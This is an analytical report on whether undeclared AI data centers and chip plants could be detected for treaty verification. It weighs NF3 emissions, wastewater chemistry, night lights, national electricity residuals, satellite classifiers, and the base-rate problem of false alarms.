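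The estimate of NF3 emissions from China and Taiwan has an uncertainty of 200 tonnes in either direction. About 120 plants like the one in Arizona would together emit that much. Five plants without abatement might emit as much, assuming that the Arizona equipment also destroys 96 percent of the gas. The extra CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were thousands of times larger than the Arizona plant's NF3 emissions.

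Atmospheric estimates for a single country can also vary widely from year to year. *Revealing the global emission gaps for fully fluorinated greenhouse gases* lists estimates of Japan's NF3 emissions of 750 ± 332 tonnes in 2014 and 110 ± 390 in 2015. Inventories, which add up emissions from industry data, gave 65 tonnes or less in both years. The 85 percent drop in the atmospheric estimates is surely too large to reflect a one-year decline in Japan's chip industry.

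Comparing measured emissions with official reports is not a reliable way to find hidden chip plants. In the years when both figures exist, China's reports account for only 34 to 41 percent of the CF4 that An and colleagues measured, which leaves thousands of tonnes a year unreported. Most of that probably comes from ordinary aluminium smelters whose emissions the official figures underestimate.

If the Arizona plant did emit 1.7 tonnes of NF3 a year, an instrument near the fence could easily detect the plant, but a station in a neighboring country would have almost no chance. Five kilometers downwind, in a plume 1 km wide and 300 meters deep with a wind of 3 meters per second, the plant would add about 20 parts per trillion to a background of perhaps 4. At 500 km, in a plume 100 km wide and 1 km deep with a wind of 5 meters per second, it would add less than 0.04 parts per trillion, about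 1 percent of the background.

Good abatement weakens the signal even near a factory, and it can affect emissions more than how advanced the chips are. TSMC's older plant in Shanghai reported direct emissions equivalent to 128,580 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, over four times those of its newer plant in Arizona. A search for fluorinated gases would tend to find old factories, or those with poor abatement, first.

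A plant can also switch to other gases. In 2025, TSMC worked with suppliers on ways to reduce CF4 from etching and NF3 from depositing thin films. *Silicon Oxide Etching Process of NF3 and F3NO Plasmas* tested another cleaning gas, F3NO, and found it a promising replacement for NF3. These changes are meant to protect the climate, but a plant that switched completely would stop emitting the best airborne marker of its industry.

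### Water going in and coming out

TSMC's plants took in about 127 million cubic meters of tap water and 23 million of reclaimed water in 2025, and discharged 98 million of wastewater. The first column below scales these totals to a plant drawing 100 MW. The second is for a data center assumed to shed all its heat by evaporation and to drain its cooling water once the minerals are four times as concentrated as in the supply.

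| | Chip plant, 100 MW | Data center with cooling towers, 100 MW | Data center with a closed loop and dry coolers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in, per day | 12,500 m³ | 4,700 m³ | Almost none |
| Waste water, per day | 8,200 m³ | 1,200 m³ | Almost none |
| Share discharged | 65% | 25% | – |
| What the waste water contains | Treated acids, ammonia, fluoride, traces of metals | Ordinary minerals and treatment chemicals | – |

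Chip plants discharge a larger share of their water than data centers do because they use much of it for washing, which dirties the water without evaporating it. If an outsider could measure the water flowing in and out, the ratio would help tell a chip plant from a data center, but not from a paper mill or a display factory, which also do a lot of washing.

A chip factory's water use is hard to hide from the local utility. TSMC uses 98,000 cubic meters a day at the Hsinchu Science Park, 14.8 percent of the regional supply, and 120,000 at its Tainan site, 12.4 percent of the supply there. In Taichung, where the regional supply is larger, its share is 3.9 percent. A plant with its own wells might not appear in the utility's records, and TSMC's joint venture in Kumamoto, Japan, relies on groundwater.

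Water use can help reveal a chip plant before it starts making chips for sale. New TSMC plants, several of them still testing their production lines, accounted for about 20 percent of the company's tap water use in 2025. Excluding them lowers average use per printed layer from 153 liters to 122, because they used a lot of water but produced little.

The volume of water a chip factory takes in is a poor guide to how many chips it makes. TSMC recycled 319 million cubic meters of water in 2025, more than twice what it took in. A plant that recycled less could need far more fresh water to make the same number of chips.

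### The most distinctive trace

The chemistry of a chip plant's waste water identifies it better than the volume does. TSMC sorts its waste water into 39 streams. Some contain hydrofluoric acid, and another contains TMAH, a chemical that develops the printed patterns. Others come from polishing the wafers and carry copper or cobalt, metals that connect a chip's transistors. Display factories use some of the same acids and developers, but the combination of these chemicals with copper and cobalt from polishing is very characteristic of advanced chip production.

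An inspector would have to sample a chip factory's waste water inside the plant or at its own outlet. TSMC treats its waste water and recovers copper and cobalt for sale. In Taiwan it sends the rest to treatment plants that serve whole science parks, so the water mixes with waste from the parks' other tenants before it reaches a river. In Arizona the company is building a plant designed to recycle nearly all its waste water, which would leave very little to sample downstream.

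NF3 in the air just outside the fence is the next best evidence. It would strongly suggest electronics manufacturing, but the factory might make displays or solar cells instead of chips. A steady 100 MW load and a large water supply are weaker signs, because many ordinary factories have both. They may be the only signs available to an outsider who can't get within a few kilometers.

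## Would an unusual expansion show in night lights or national electricity totals?

An analyst who can't get near a site, or hasn't identified one, can still use records that cover a whole country. Satellites photograph most of the inhabited world every night, and most governments publish national electricity use. Both records track economic growth fairly well over many years, but neither is precise enough to reveal one large data center in the national figures of China or the United States.

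### From moonlit clouds to city lights

The longest record of light at night comes from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP), a series of US Air Force weather satellites. Their sensors amplify faint light about a million times so that forecasters can see clouds by moonlight, and they also pick up street lamps, gas flares and fishing boats. Since 2012, VIIRS, the instrument that detects gas flares by their heat, has provided a much better record through its band for faint visible light.

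| | DMSP | VIIRS |
|---|---|---|
| Digital archive begins | 1992 | 2012 |
| Pixel size | About 2.7 km, resampled to a 1 km grid | About 750 m |
| Brightness scale | 64 steps | 16,384 steps |
| Usual time of observation | Evening, drifting as each satellite ages | About 1:30 a.m. |
| Calibration in orbit | None | Yes |

The DMSP brightness scale stops at 63, so a city center and its suburbs can get the same value, an error known as saturation. The images also spread light over neighboring land. According to *Poverty Mapping* (2026), each value in the smoothed data is the average of a block of 25 fine pixels. In *Night Lights in Economics*, Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson (2020) report that the Tanzanian town of Bagamoyo has a lit area of 55 square kilometers in the DMSP data and 11 in the VIIRS data.

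Moonlight causes a subtler error because the DMSP satellites raise their amplification as the moon wanes and lower it as the moon waxes, and the data don't include the settings. In 2008, the average brightness of China's lit pixels was 10.7 in one DMSP satellite's data and 16.6 in another's. Sicily is a useful check because its population hardly changed over two decades. Its brightness still changed by an average of about 6 percent a year in the DMSP data, compared with 1.7 percent in the VIIRS data.

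*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) joins the two records into one annual series from 1992 to 2023, corrected for saturation, blurring and the change of satellites. In the low-income places it studied, the corrected series predicted local development better than the raw data did.

Snow reflects lamplight upward, so a town can look brighter to VIIRS after a snowfall with the same lamps on. VIIRS also can't detect blue light, which is part of the light from white LEDs. A city that replaces orange sodium lamps with white LEDs can therefore look dimmer from orbit even if its streets look just as bright to a pedestrian. And VIIRS passes over at about 1:30 a.m., when most shops and restaurants have closed. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, imagine a diner in Iowa that adds outdoor tables and stays open until nine because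 local farmers are doing well. VIIRS would miss the extra business.

These effects can be large for whole countries. In *Satellite imagery reveals increasing volatility in human night-time activity*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed nine years of nightly VIIRS images. They corrected for moonlight, the atmosphere and the viewing angle, according to Physics Today's *Brightness of the night sky is volatile*, and found that the world's light increased by 34 percent between 2014 and 2022. NASA reports that over the same period light fell by 33 percent in France, 22 percent in the United Kingdom and 21 percent in the Netherlands as LEDs and energy saving spread, but none of those economies shrank nearly that much.

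### The bright dot

Light at night mostly depends on where people are and which lamps they leave on. *Correlation Between Nighttime Light and Various Statistical Indicators in Japan* (2026) found that the amount of light in a municipality was strongly associated with commerce, especially retail and the density of stores. Ports load ships under floodlights, and construction sites often stay lit all night for security.

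A data center's brightness at night gives almost no information about its electrical load, because its computers add nothing to the light it emits. In one experiment, researchers set up eight 1,000-watt sodium lamps with reflectors in dark wilderness, and DMSP satellites detected them on only about half the nights. Those lamps drew 8 kilowatts, 1/12,500 of the load of a 100 MW data center.

Even so, a new data center can be easy to see. The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared satellite images of American data centers from before and after construction. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Wright describes a "massive increase" in light at the site that doesn't spread to the surrounding area. After construction, a data center needs few workers on site and buys most of its supplies elsewhere. The wider community around a large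 factory, such as Intel's chip complex in Chandler, Arizona, which employs nearly 10,000 people, may brighten over time as workers and suppliers move in.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but the article doesn't give the size of the increase or compare data centers with warehouses, which also have floodlit construction sites and parking lots. The related paper, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026), covers about 770 facilities and is mainly about jobs. Its synthetic control compares each county with a weighted mix of other counties that had developed similarly until the data center arrived. It found that private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent.

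A new bright dot on dark land is therefore a reason to look at the site in sharper images. If the towns around it stay dim, the site probably employs few people. An automated factory could look the same, since it would have few workers who need houses or restaurants nearby.

Many other things make bright dots too. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Global evidence for a consistent spatial footprint of intra-urban centers*, used peaks in VIIRS brightness to map 15,533 centers of activity in cities around the world. They then used an AI model to check satellite images of every site, and it flagged about 4 percent, or around 620, as likely misidentified, mostly chemical plants. Changes in light are also common. Nature Asia reports that light changed at least once between 2014 and 2022 on 3.51 million square kilometers, an area larger than India.

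Night lights are much better at revealing a new town. In late 1998, people discovered sapphires and rubies near Ilakaka in southern Madagascar, then little more than a truck stop. The DMSP satellites had recorded no light there from 1992 to 1998. Over the next five years a patch of light appeared and grew, and the population eventually reached about 20,000. A remote industrial project that needed thousands of workers would probably show up in the same way.

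### Turning light into growth

The Ilakaka case comes from Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, the study that made night lights popular among economists. They wanted a check on gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, because many poor countries measure it badly. They compared GDP with DMSP light in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. To remove lasting differences between countries, they compared each country with its own average. They also subtracted whatever was common to all countries in a given year, such as a change of satellite. The result was a simple rule for prediction:

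predicted GDP growth = 0.28 × growth in light

If a country's light grows by 10 percent more than usual, the best guess is that its GDP has grown by 2.8 percent more than usual. Light explained about 21 percent of the variation in GDP that remained after these adjustments. For growth over the whole period from 1992–93 to 2005–06, the corresponding estimate was 3.2 percent, and light explained 28 percent of the differences in GDP growth.

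*Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space* estimates that when GDP in an emerging or developing economy changes by 1 percent, light changes by about 1.55 percent. If light were a perfect measure, the multiplier for estimating GDP growth from light growth would be 1 ÷ 1.55, or about 0.65. The multiplier is lower, at 0.3, because much of the change in measured light is noise and a sensible forecaster reacts to only part of it.

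Henderson and colleagues then combined light with official statistics:

best estimate = weight × official growth + (1 − weight) × growth predicted from light

For countries with very poor statistics, the best estimate gave roughly equal weight to official growth figures and growth estimated from night lights. If such a country reports 6 percent growth and the estimate from lights is 3 percent, the best estimate is about 4.5 percent. For some countries, the combined estimate differed from the official one by up to three percentage points a year.

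Night light also seems to respond slowly to an economic crisis. Indonesia's GDP fell by 13 percent between 1997 and 1998, but its night light fell by only 6 percent. Street lamps last for decades, and a city rarely removes them in a recession.

Other economists were more cautious from the start. In 2011, Xi Chen and William Nordhaus concluded that DMSP data were likely to improve output estimates only for countries with the worst statistics, home to less than 9 percent of the world's people. Gibson, Kim and Li later showed that the multiplier changes with the size of the area. These are their VIIRS results for 2012 to 2019:

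| | Counties | Provinces or states |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| United States | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Applying the multiplier from Chinese provinces to American states would overestimate the effect on GDP about tenfold. In the United States, night light has been declining while the economy has grown by about 2 percent a year.

Gibson and colleagues also examined lit area and brightness separately. In American counties, GDP growth was associated with growth in lit area but had little relation to changes in brightness. If the same is true of industrial sites, a factory built on farmland is much more likely to stand out than one added to an already bright industrial park.

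### Do autocracies exaggerate their growth?

Night lights can also help check the growth figures of governments that might lie about their economies. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official GDP with DMSP light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using Freedom House ratings to measure political freedom. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a true rate of 2 percent becomes 2.7 percent in the official figures, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains.

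Martinez still found a gap between autocracies and democracies after allowing for income, economic structure and many other differences. Such differences could have produced a gap without any exaggeration. Steel adds more visible light than software, for example, and Henderson and colleagues found signs of a lower multiplier in rich countries, many of which are democracies. The gap was also larger when a government had more reason to exaggerate or faced fewer constraints.

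Luis Martinez's best evidence that autocracies overstate GDP is in the components that seem too high. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, he explains that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption but not trade figures, because other countries can check those. A difference in street lighting wouldn't produce that pattern.

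Democracies aren't a perfect baseline, though. Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that support for a government tends to rise after it overstates growth. An overstatement of around 1 percent was associated with a 0.5 percent increase in voters' intention to support it. If democracies also exaggerate a little, autocracies exaggerate by more than Martinez's 35 percent.

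### One country in one year

Martinez's result is an average over many countries and years, so applying it to a single country or year would be a mistake. Henderson and colleagues give enough detail to calculate the typical error in predicting GDP from night lights. For low- and middle-income countries with good statistics, it was about 8 percent of GDP, or about 5 percent when each country is allowed its own growth trend. For the countries with the worst statistics, the error was 13 percent, or 8 percent with growth trends, partly because their official GDP is wrong.

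If a government reports 5 percent growth when the true figure is 3.7 percent, it exaggerates growth by 35 percent. But the gap of 1.3 points is much smaller than the typical error, so one year of light data couldn't reveal it. Nor could it reveal a large construction project. A 1 GW AI data center costs $30 billion, which is 6 percent of GDP in a $500 billion economy. Spread over two years of construction, that is 3 percent a year, also less than the typical error, and much of the money would go abroad to pay for chips.

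Night lights predict growth even less well at the local level. Changes in VIIRS light explained only 3 to 7 percent of the variation in GDP growth among counties in China and the United States, so they are almost useless for measuring growth in a single county.

### Electricity as a measure of growth

Economists used electricity to track growth long before they used satellites. Until 2005, the US Federal Reserve based its monthly index of industrial production partly on the amount of power that utilities delivered to industry. In one study, the International Monetary Fund used electricity consumption to check Jamaica's official growth in the 1990s, which averaged 0.3 percent a year. It concluded that the true rate was 2.7 percentage points higher because statisticians had missed growth in the informal economy.

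Henderson and colleagues found that electricity use predicted GDP about as well as night lights did in the 128 countries with data. Using both improved the prediction only modestly. Their electricity figures leave out small off-grid generators.

These comparisons work only if a country uses a fairly stable amount of electricity for each dollar of GDP:

growth in electricity use ≈ growth in GDP + growth in electricity used per dollar of GDP

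The last term can change for many ordinary reasons, including a shift in the mix of industries. The Tomago smelter uses about 8.4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours) a year to make metal worth roughly $1.5 billion at a price of $2,500 a tonne. A bank or software company with the same revenue would use a tiny fraction of that electricity. Opening a smelter would therefore sharply raise a country's electricity use while adding little to its GDP.

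More efficient equipment lowers the ratio of electricity use to economic output. American electricity use was nearly flat between 2007 and 2021, while the economy grew by about a quarter. Electrification raises the ratio, because a driver who switches from gasoline to a battery car uses more electricity to make the same trips. At 3,000 kilowatt-hours per car a year, about 2.9 million battery cars use as much electricity as a data center drawing a constant 1 GW, and Chinese buyers bought more than twice that many in 2024.

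A hot summer also raises demand for air conditioning without adding much to GDP. A leap day lengthens the year by about 0.27 percent. In a country that uses 10,000 TWh a year, that adds about 27 TWh, the annual use of three such data centers.

China's figures show how much the ratio can shift. According to official data, GDP grew by 5.0 percent in both 2024 and 2025, while electricity use grew by 6.8 percent in 2024 and 5.0 percent in 2025. The 1.8-point difference in 2024 was about 166 TWh, equal to 19 GW running all year. A leap day, a hot summer and millions of new electric cars are enough to explain it without a secret project.

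### The national residual

The CIA economists who studied the Urals subtracted ordinary use from a regional total to estimate what the atomic plants consumed. Someone looking for a hidden data center could do the same for a whole country:

residual = reported electricity use − expected electricity use

Suppose a country uses 10,000 TWh a year, a little less than China does now, and an analyst can predict ordinary use to within 1 percent. The margin of error is then 100 TWh, which over the 8,760 hours in a year equals a constant 11.4 GW. A campus that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh, or 0.09 percent of the total, so eleven such campuses would together use less than the margin of error.

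Epoch AI considers it typical for data centers to use 60 to 80 percent of their full capacity. At that rate, all the AI data centers in its database would together use roughly 100 to 140 TWh a year. Even if they were all in this country, an error of 1.4 percent in its national electricity total could hide their consumption.

More years of data wouldn't help much. If the errors in different years were independent, averaging would shrink the error with the square root of the number of years, so reducing it from 1 percent to the size of one campus would take about 130 years of data. Better modeling of the weather and the economy would help more, but even an error of 0.1 percent is 10 TWh, more than the campus uses.

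A government that wanted to hide the campus could also falsify its electricity statistics. If 5 percent of the country's electricity is lost in its power lines, the losses come to 500 TWh a year. Raising the reported losses by one-fiftieth would hide 10 TWh of consumption, and an outsider would have a hard time disproving the higher figure.

### How good are the forecasts?

An error of 1 percent is realistic for a national forecast. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, publishes a forecast at the start of each year.

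| Year | Forecast growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 6% | 6.7% |
| 2024 | About 6% | 6.8% |
| 2025 | About 6% | 5.0% |

The forecasts missed by 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points, in both directions. World forecasts have been no more accurate. In January 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected world electricity demand to grow by an average of 3.4 percent a year through 2026. Demand grew by 4.3 percent in 2024 and about 3 percent in 2025.

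The next table shows how much ordinary growth a hidden project would have to stand out from. The totals are rounded and cover 2025, the latest full year. The data center figures are IEA estimates for 2024.

| | Total use | Growth in one year | Growth as constant power | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,200 TWh | About 2% | About 10 GW | About 185 TWh |
| China | 10,400 TWh | 5.0% | About 56 GW | About 100 TWh |
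| World | 28,500 TWh | About 3% | About 95 GW | 415 TWh |

China therefore adds the equivalent of a 1 GW campus roughly every six and a half days. Breaking the total down by industry narrows the search somewhat. Electricity use in China's telecom, software and information services grew by 17 percent in 2025, more than three times as fast as the national total. A hidden data center's electricity use would be counted in that category only if its operator registered it honestly.

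Forecasts for data centers alone have been much worse than forecasts for whole countries. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that American data centers had used 61 TWh the year before and warned that they could use more than 100 TWh by 2011. According to a later estimate, they used only 67 to 86 TWh in 2010, because the recession slowed server purchases and operators used their servers more efficiently.

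Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then made the opposite mistake, underestimating growth. In 2016 it projected that American data centers would use about 73 TWh in 2020. By its own later estimate, they used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023. Its latest projection, for 2028, ranges from 325 to 580 TWh. The difference equals 29 GW running all year, so dozens of extra campuses could open without pushing the total outside the expected range.

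Utilities' combined forecast of five-year growth in American peak demand also rose quickly, from 23 GW in 2022 to 128 GW in 2024, according to the consulting firm Grid Strategies. Some of that increase surely reflects speculative requests for grid connections, so an analyst who used such forecasts as the baseline for ordinary growth could miss a real buildup.

### Where one campus stands out

A campus is easier to notice in a smaller electricity total. The table assumes that the campus draws 1 GW all year and that the analyst's error is 1 percent everywhere.

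| Place | Annual use | 1% error as constant power | Campus as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country using 10,000 TWh | 10,000 TWh | 11,400 MW | 0.09% |
| United States | 4,200 TWh | 4,800 MW | 0.2% |
| Texas grid (ERCOT) | 460 TWh | 525 MW | 1.9% |
| Ireland | 32 TWh | 37 MW | 27% |
| Seattle | 9 TWh | 10 MW | 97% |

In practice, the percentage error is usually larger for a small area, because one new factory or a cold month matters more there. A 3 percent error would be about 1.6 GW in Texas, enough to hide the campus, but only about 110 MW in Ireland, where the campus would be nine times as large as the error.

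Data centers have also changed the national total in Ireland. The country's statistics office found that they used 5 percent of metered electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, accounting for most of the growth in between. The figures come from the meter records of known data centers. Even if the office had not known about them, the growth in the total would have been hard to explain by homes and ordinary businesses alone.

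A government as small as Ireland's would also find it harder to falsify the record. If it ran the campus on imported gas, power plants that are 55 percent efficient would need about 16 TWh of extra fuel a year, and the exporting country would have its own record of the sale.

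## How often would an alarm about a single site be right?

National electricity totals can suggest that power is going somewhere unexpected, but they don't show which site to investigate. An analyst might look for places that use a lot of power, release a lot of heat and have large cooling systems. Factories, hospitals and ordinary data centers also fit that description. An alarm is worth acting on only if these innocent sites don't greatly outnumber the real cases, and there are far more of them when the search includes smaller sites.

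### Look-alikes at three sizes

Koopmanschap and Barten compare AI data centers of three sizes with ordinary American buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW, usually has tall cooling towers on the ground or a large plant of water-cooled chillers. Such equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, which would seldom need so much cooling for any other purpose. Among American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square meters, 3 percent have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

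The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, and almost all of them are below that size, so even at three percent, well over 100,000 small buildings have a cooling tower. The data center is unusual because its towers are so large, and an analyst needs an image sharp enough to show their size.

Clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents generally use air-cooled chillers of the kind found at hospitals and hotels. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter container, and its air conditioners look like those of a shop. The building counts in the table are the percentages that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, multiplied by 5.9 million buildings.

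| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | About 10 MW | About 1 MW | About 100 kW |
| Outdoor cooling | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Air-cooled chillers | Packaged air conditioners |
| Ordinary places that look similar | Very large buildings, some factories | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Shops and small offices |
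| US commercial buildings with such equipment | No count at this scale | About 180,000 with central chillers | About 2.5 million |
| Data centers worldwide with at least this load | 335 to 1,325 | Somewhere between the other two figures | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The data center counts date from 2023, before much of the AI building boom, so today's numbers are surely higher. Electricity records don't solve the problem either, because many ordinary customers also draw a steady 1 MW or 100 kW.

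### Can a program find data centers in satellite images?

The 10 MW limit comes from a satellite image classifier that the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range, or lower with a better classifier.

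The paper doesn't give the number of sites above 10 MW, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If Clymer's classifier found 10 out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it found 100 out of 100, that lower bound would rise to 97 percent. The paper acknowledges that its threshold rests on this single analysis and that a more determined search might find smaller sites.

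They also don't say how many ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flagged. That number matters more, because a classifier that flagged every large building in the country would find every large data center.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of errors. The researchers tested seven pretrained image models on 18,756 satellite images of infrastructure from all seven continents. Each image covers a 600-meter square at the ten-meter resolution of free Sentinel satellite images. They took the training and test sites from different 200 km blocks so that a model couldn't do well just by memorizing a neighborhood. The best model, trained on 1.7 billion ordinary web photographs, beat models trained on satellite images.

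Its score for data centers was 77.6 percent on a measure called F1, which combines two rates:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of real data centers that the model finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are right. If the two are equal, both are 77.6 percent, and about 22 of every 100 sites the model calls data centers are something else.

The best scores for the two main types of substation were only 39 and 33 percent, but these may understate how well a model can recognize substations in general, and so how useful substations are for recognizing data centers. The models had to tell the types apart, and the types look nearly identical at this resolution. The labels, taken from the volunteer-made map OpenStreetMap, are also unreliable. When the researchers checked substations in Maine and New Hampshire by hand, they could clearly assign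 only 42 percent to one type.

A search of a whole country would be much harder than this test, in which every image was centered on a piece of infrastructure. The land area of the contiguous United States would fill about 21 million squares the size of those images, nearly all of them fields, forests and houses. A program that wrongly flagged one square in 1,000 would raise about 21,000 false alarms. That is more than the roughly 13,000 data centers that a commercial database lists worldwide, according to Princeton University's *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base*.

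General-purpose image detectors do worse. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested programs that look for whatever object a user names. One of them, OWLv2, raised 2.2 false alarms for each correct detection, so about 31 percent of its alarms were right. Another, Grounding DINO, raised fewer false alarms but missed more objects, and none of the programs did well on both measures. The researchers note that OWLv2's error rate might be acceptable in search and rescue, where people can discard the false alarms and missing someone is worse. False alarms are a more serious problem for a government about to accuse another of breaking a treaty.

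### One site among a thousand

Suppose there is one secret AI data center among 1,000 ordinary sites. This is a realistic number for sites above 10 MW. China alone had 633 "hyperscale and large" data centers in 2023, according to Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*. Suppose also that a test catches 95 percent of secret sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of ordinary ones. On average it will produce 0.95 true alarms and 20 false ones:

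chance that an alarm is right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 20) = 4.5 percent

When there is an alarm, the chance that the site is secret is only 4.5 percent, because ordinary sites are so much more common. This seems too low because people tend to confuse it with the chance that a secret site sets off an alarm, which is 95 percent.

The test is still useful because it shortens the list from 1,001 sites to about 21, each about 45 times as likely to be the secret one as it was before the test. That justifies ordering sharper images of those sites, but it is far too weak a basis for threatening another country.

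The calculation also assumes that a secret site exists. If monitors think the chance that one exists is only one in ten, an alarm is right about 0.5 percent of the time. If there are ten secret sites among the 1,000 ordinary ones, it is right 32 percent of the time.

For an alarm to be right half the time when there is one secret site, the test could wrongly flag only about one ordinary site in 1,050. This would be difficult to prove, because even a test that made no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary sites could still have a false alarm rate of 0.3 percent. To be confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers would need to test about 3,000 ordinary sites without a mistake, and the world may not have that many data centers above 10 MW.

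A second test can help a great deal if its mistakes are independent of those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and monitors count only the sites that both tests flag. The secret site passes both with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The second test wrongly flags 2 percent of the 20 innocent sites, or 0.4 on average:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.4) = 69 percent

The next table repeats both calculations for other numbers of ordinary sites. A modest search at 1 MW would cover perhaps 10,000 data centers and similar-looking buildings, and a search at 100 kW would cover millions.

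| Ordinary sites for each secret one | False alarms from one test | One test right | Two independent tests right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 32% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.5% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.5% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.2% |

If monitors require two alarms, they miss about 10 percent of secret sites instead of 5. If they acted on either alarm, they would miss only 0.25 percent, but they would suspect about 40 ordinary sites, and an alarm would be right only 2.5 percent of the time.

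### Why the signs aren't independent

69 percent is far too high for a search that relies on load, heat and cooling equipment, because all three mainly measure a site's size. An ordinary 100 MW data center draws as much power as a secret one of the same size, releases as much heat and needs similar cooling equipment. If electricity records flag the ordinary site, a thermal image and a count of cooling towers will probably flag it too.

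The effect depends on how many of the first test's false alarms the second test repeats:

| False alarms repeated by the second test | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance that a double alarm is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent tests) | 0.4 | 69% |
| 10% | 2 | 31% |
| 50% | 10 | 8% |
| 100% | 20 | 4.3% |

If the second test repeats all of the first test's false alarms, using both tests is slightly worse than using the first alone, because the second test misses a few secret sites.

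The same point is easier to see with odds. Before any test, the odds that a given site is the secret one are 1 to 1,000. An alarm multiplies them by the ratio of the two alarm rates:

95 percent ÷ 2 percent = 47.5

A second alarm multiplies the odds by another 47.5 only if, among sites the first test has flagged, it is 47.5 times as likely at a secret site as at an innocent one. Once the list consists of large data centers, a sign such as high heat output is about equally likely at all of them, secret or innocent. The ratio is then close to 1, so collecting more such signs barely changes the odds.

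Measurements of size are more useful earlier in the search, when the list still includes warehouses, offices and factories. Checking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together can rule out many of them. These signs stop helping at about the point where only data centers are left.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent, and argue that combining them narrows the list more than either would alone. They are partly right, because the methods use different instruments and power monitoring can catch sites that satellites miss, such as a data center that looks like an ordinary building but stands out in the utility's records. However, both methods detect large data centers, so both will flag an innocent one.

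How a site's power use varies over time can sometimes suggest what its computers are doing. But many companies train AI models openly, so even perfect evidence of training wouldn't show that a project was secret or forbidden.

### What could separate an undeclared site from an ordinary one?

A useful second test has to rely on something other than size. The most obvious one is to check the site against a register of declared data centers. If a treaty required every country to declare its large sites, monitors could set aside those they had checked and concentrate on the rest.

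Suppose the register covers 950 of the 1,000 ordinary sites, leaving only 50 that could cause a false alarm. The same test, with its 2 percent false alarm rate, then wrongly flags one site on average instead of 20, and an alarm about an unregistered site is right 49 percent of the time. If the register covers 990 ordinary sites, that rises to 83 percent.

The United States has no public register like this. SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting* points out that the federal government publishes monthly data on power plants, which analysts can use to check their estimates, but nothing equivalent for data centers. This is correct, though SynMax has an interest in saying so because it sells its own tracking as a substitute.

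A good register may be easier to make for computing capacity than for sites. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, a proposed AI agreement between the United States and China, say that about 99 percent of AI-relevant computing is in large data centers that countries could declare. A register of those data centers could still leave out most sites, because a few hundred large ones could hold nearly all the chips while thousands of small ones held the remaining 1 percent. An alarm about a small site would still usually be false.

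A register also can't show that a declared site follows the rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into accounting for all the computing at known data centers and checking that there are no hidden ones. Satellites are of little use for the accounting, because an approved job and a forbidden one can produce the same heat.

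Ownership records are another kind of evidence. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s would draw at least 1 GW, and the records alone can't rule out a hidden site of that size. The missing chips could just as well be spread among thousands of innocent small buyers.

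A site's known owner isn't necessarily its user. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without something like a know-your-customer rule. Under such a rule, companies that rent out chips would have to identify their clients and could report suspicious ones. Client records don't depend on the size of the building, so they would remove false alarms that measurements of load and heat can't.

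A mismatch with local demand, such as a large data center in a region with few people or businesses, is a weaker clue for AI than it was in the Urals, where it worked well because power lines ran toward places with no known industry. Distance hardly matters to most AI users, so companies build where they can get power. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer. A mismatch between a site's declared purpose and its equipment would be more informative, for example if a building registered as a warehouse had enough cooling for 50 MW.

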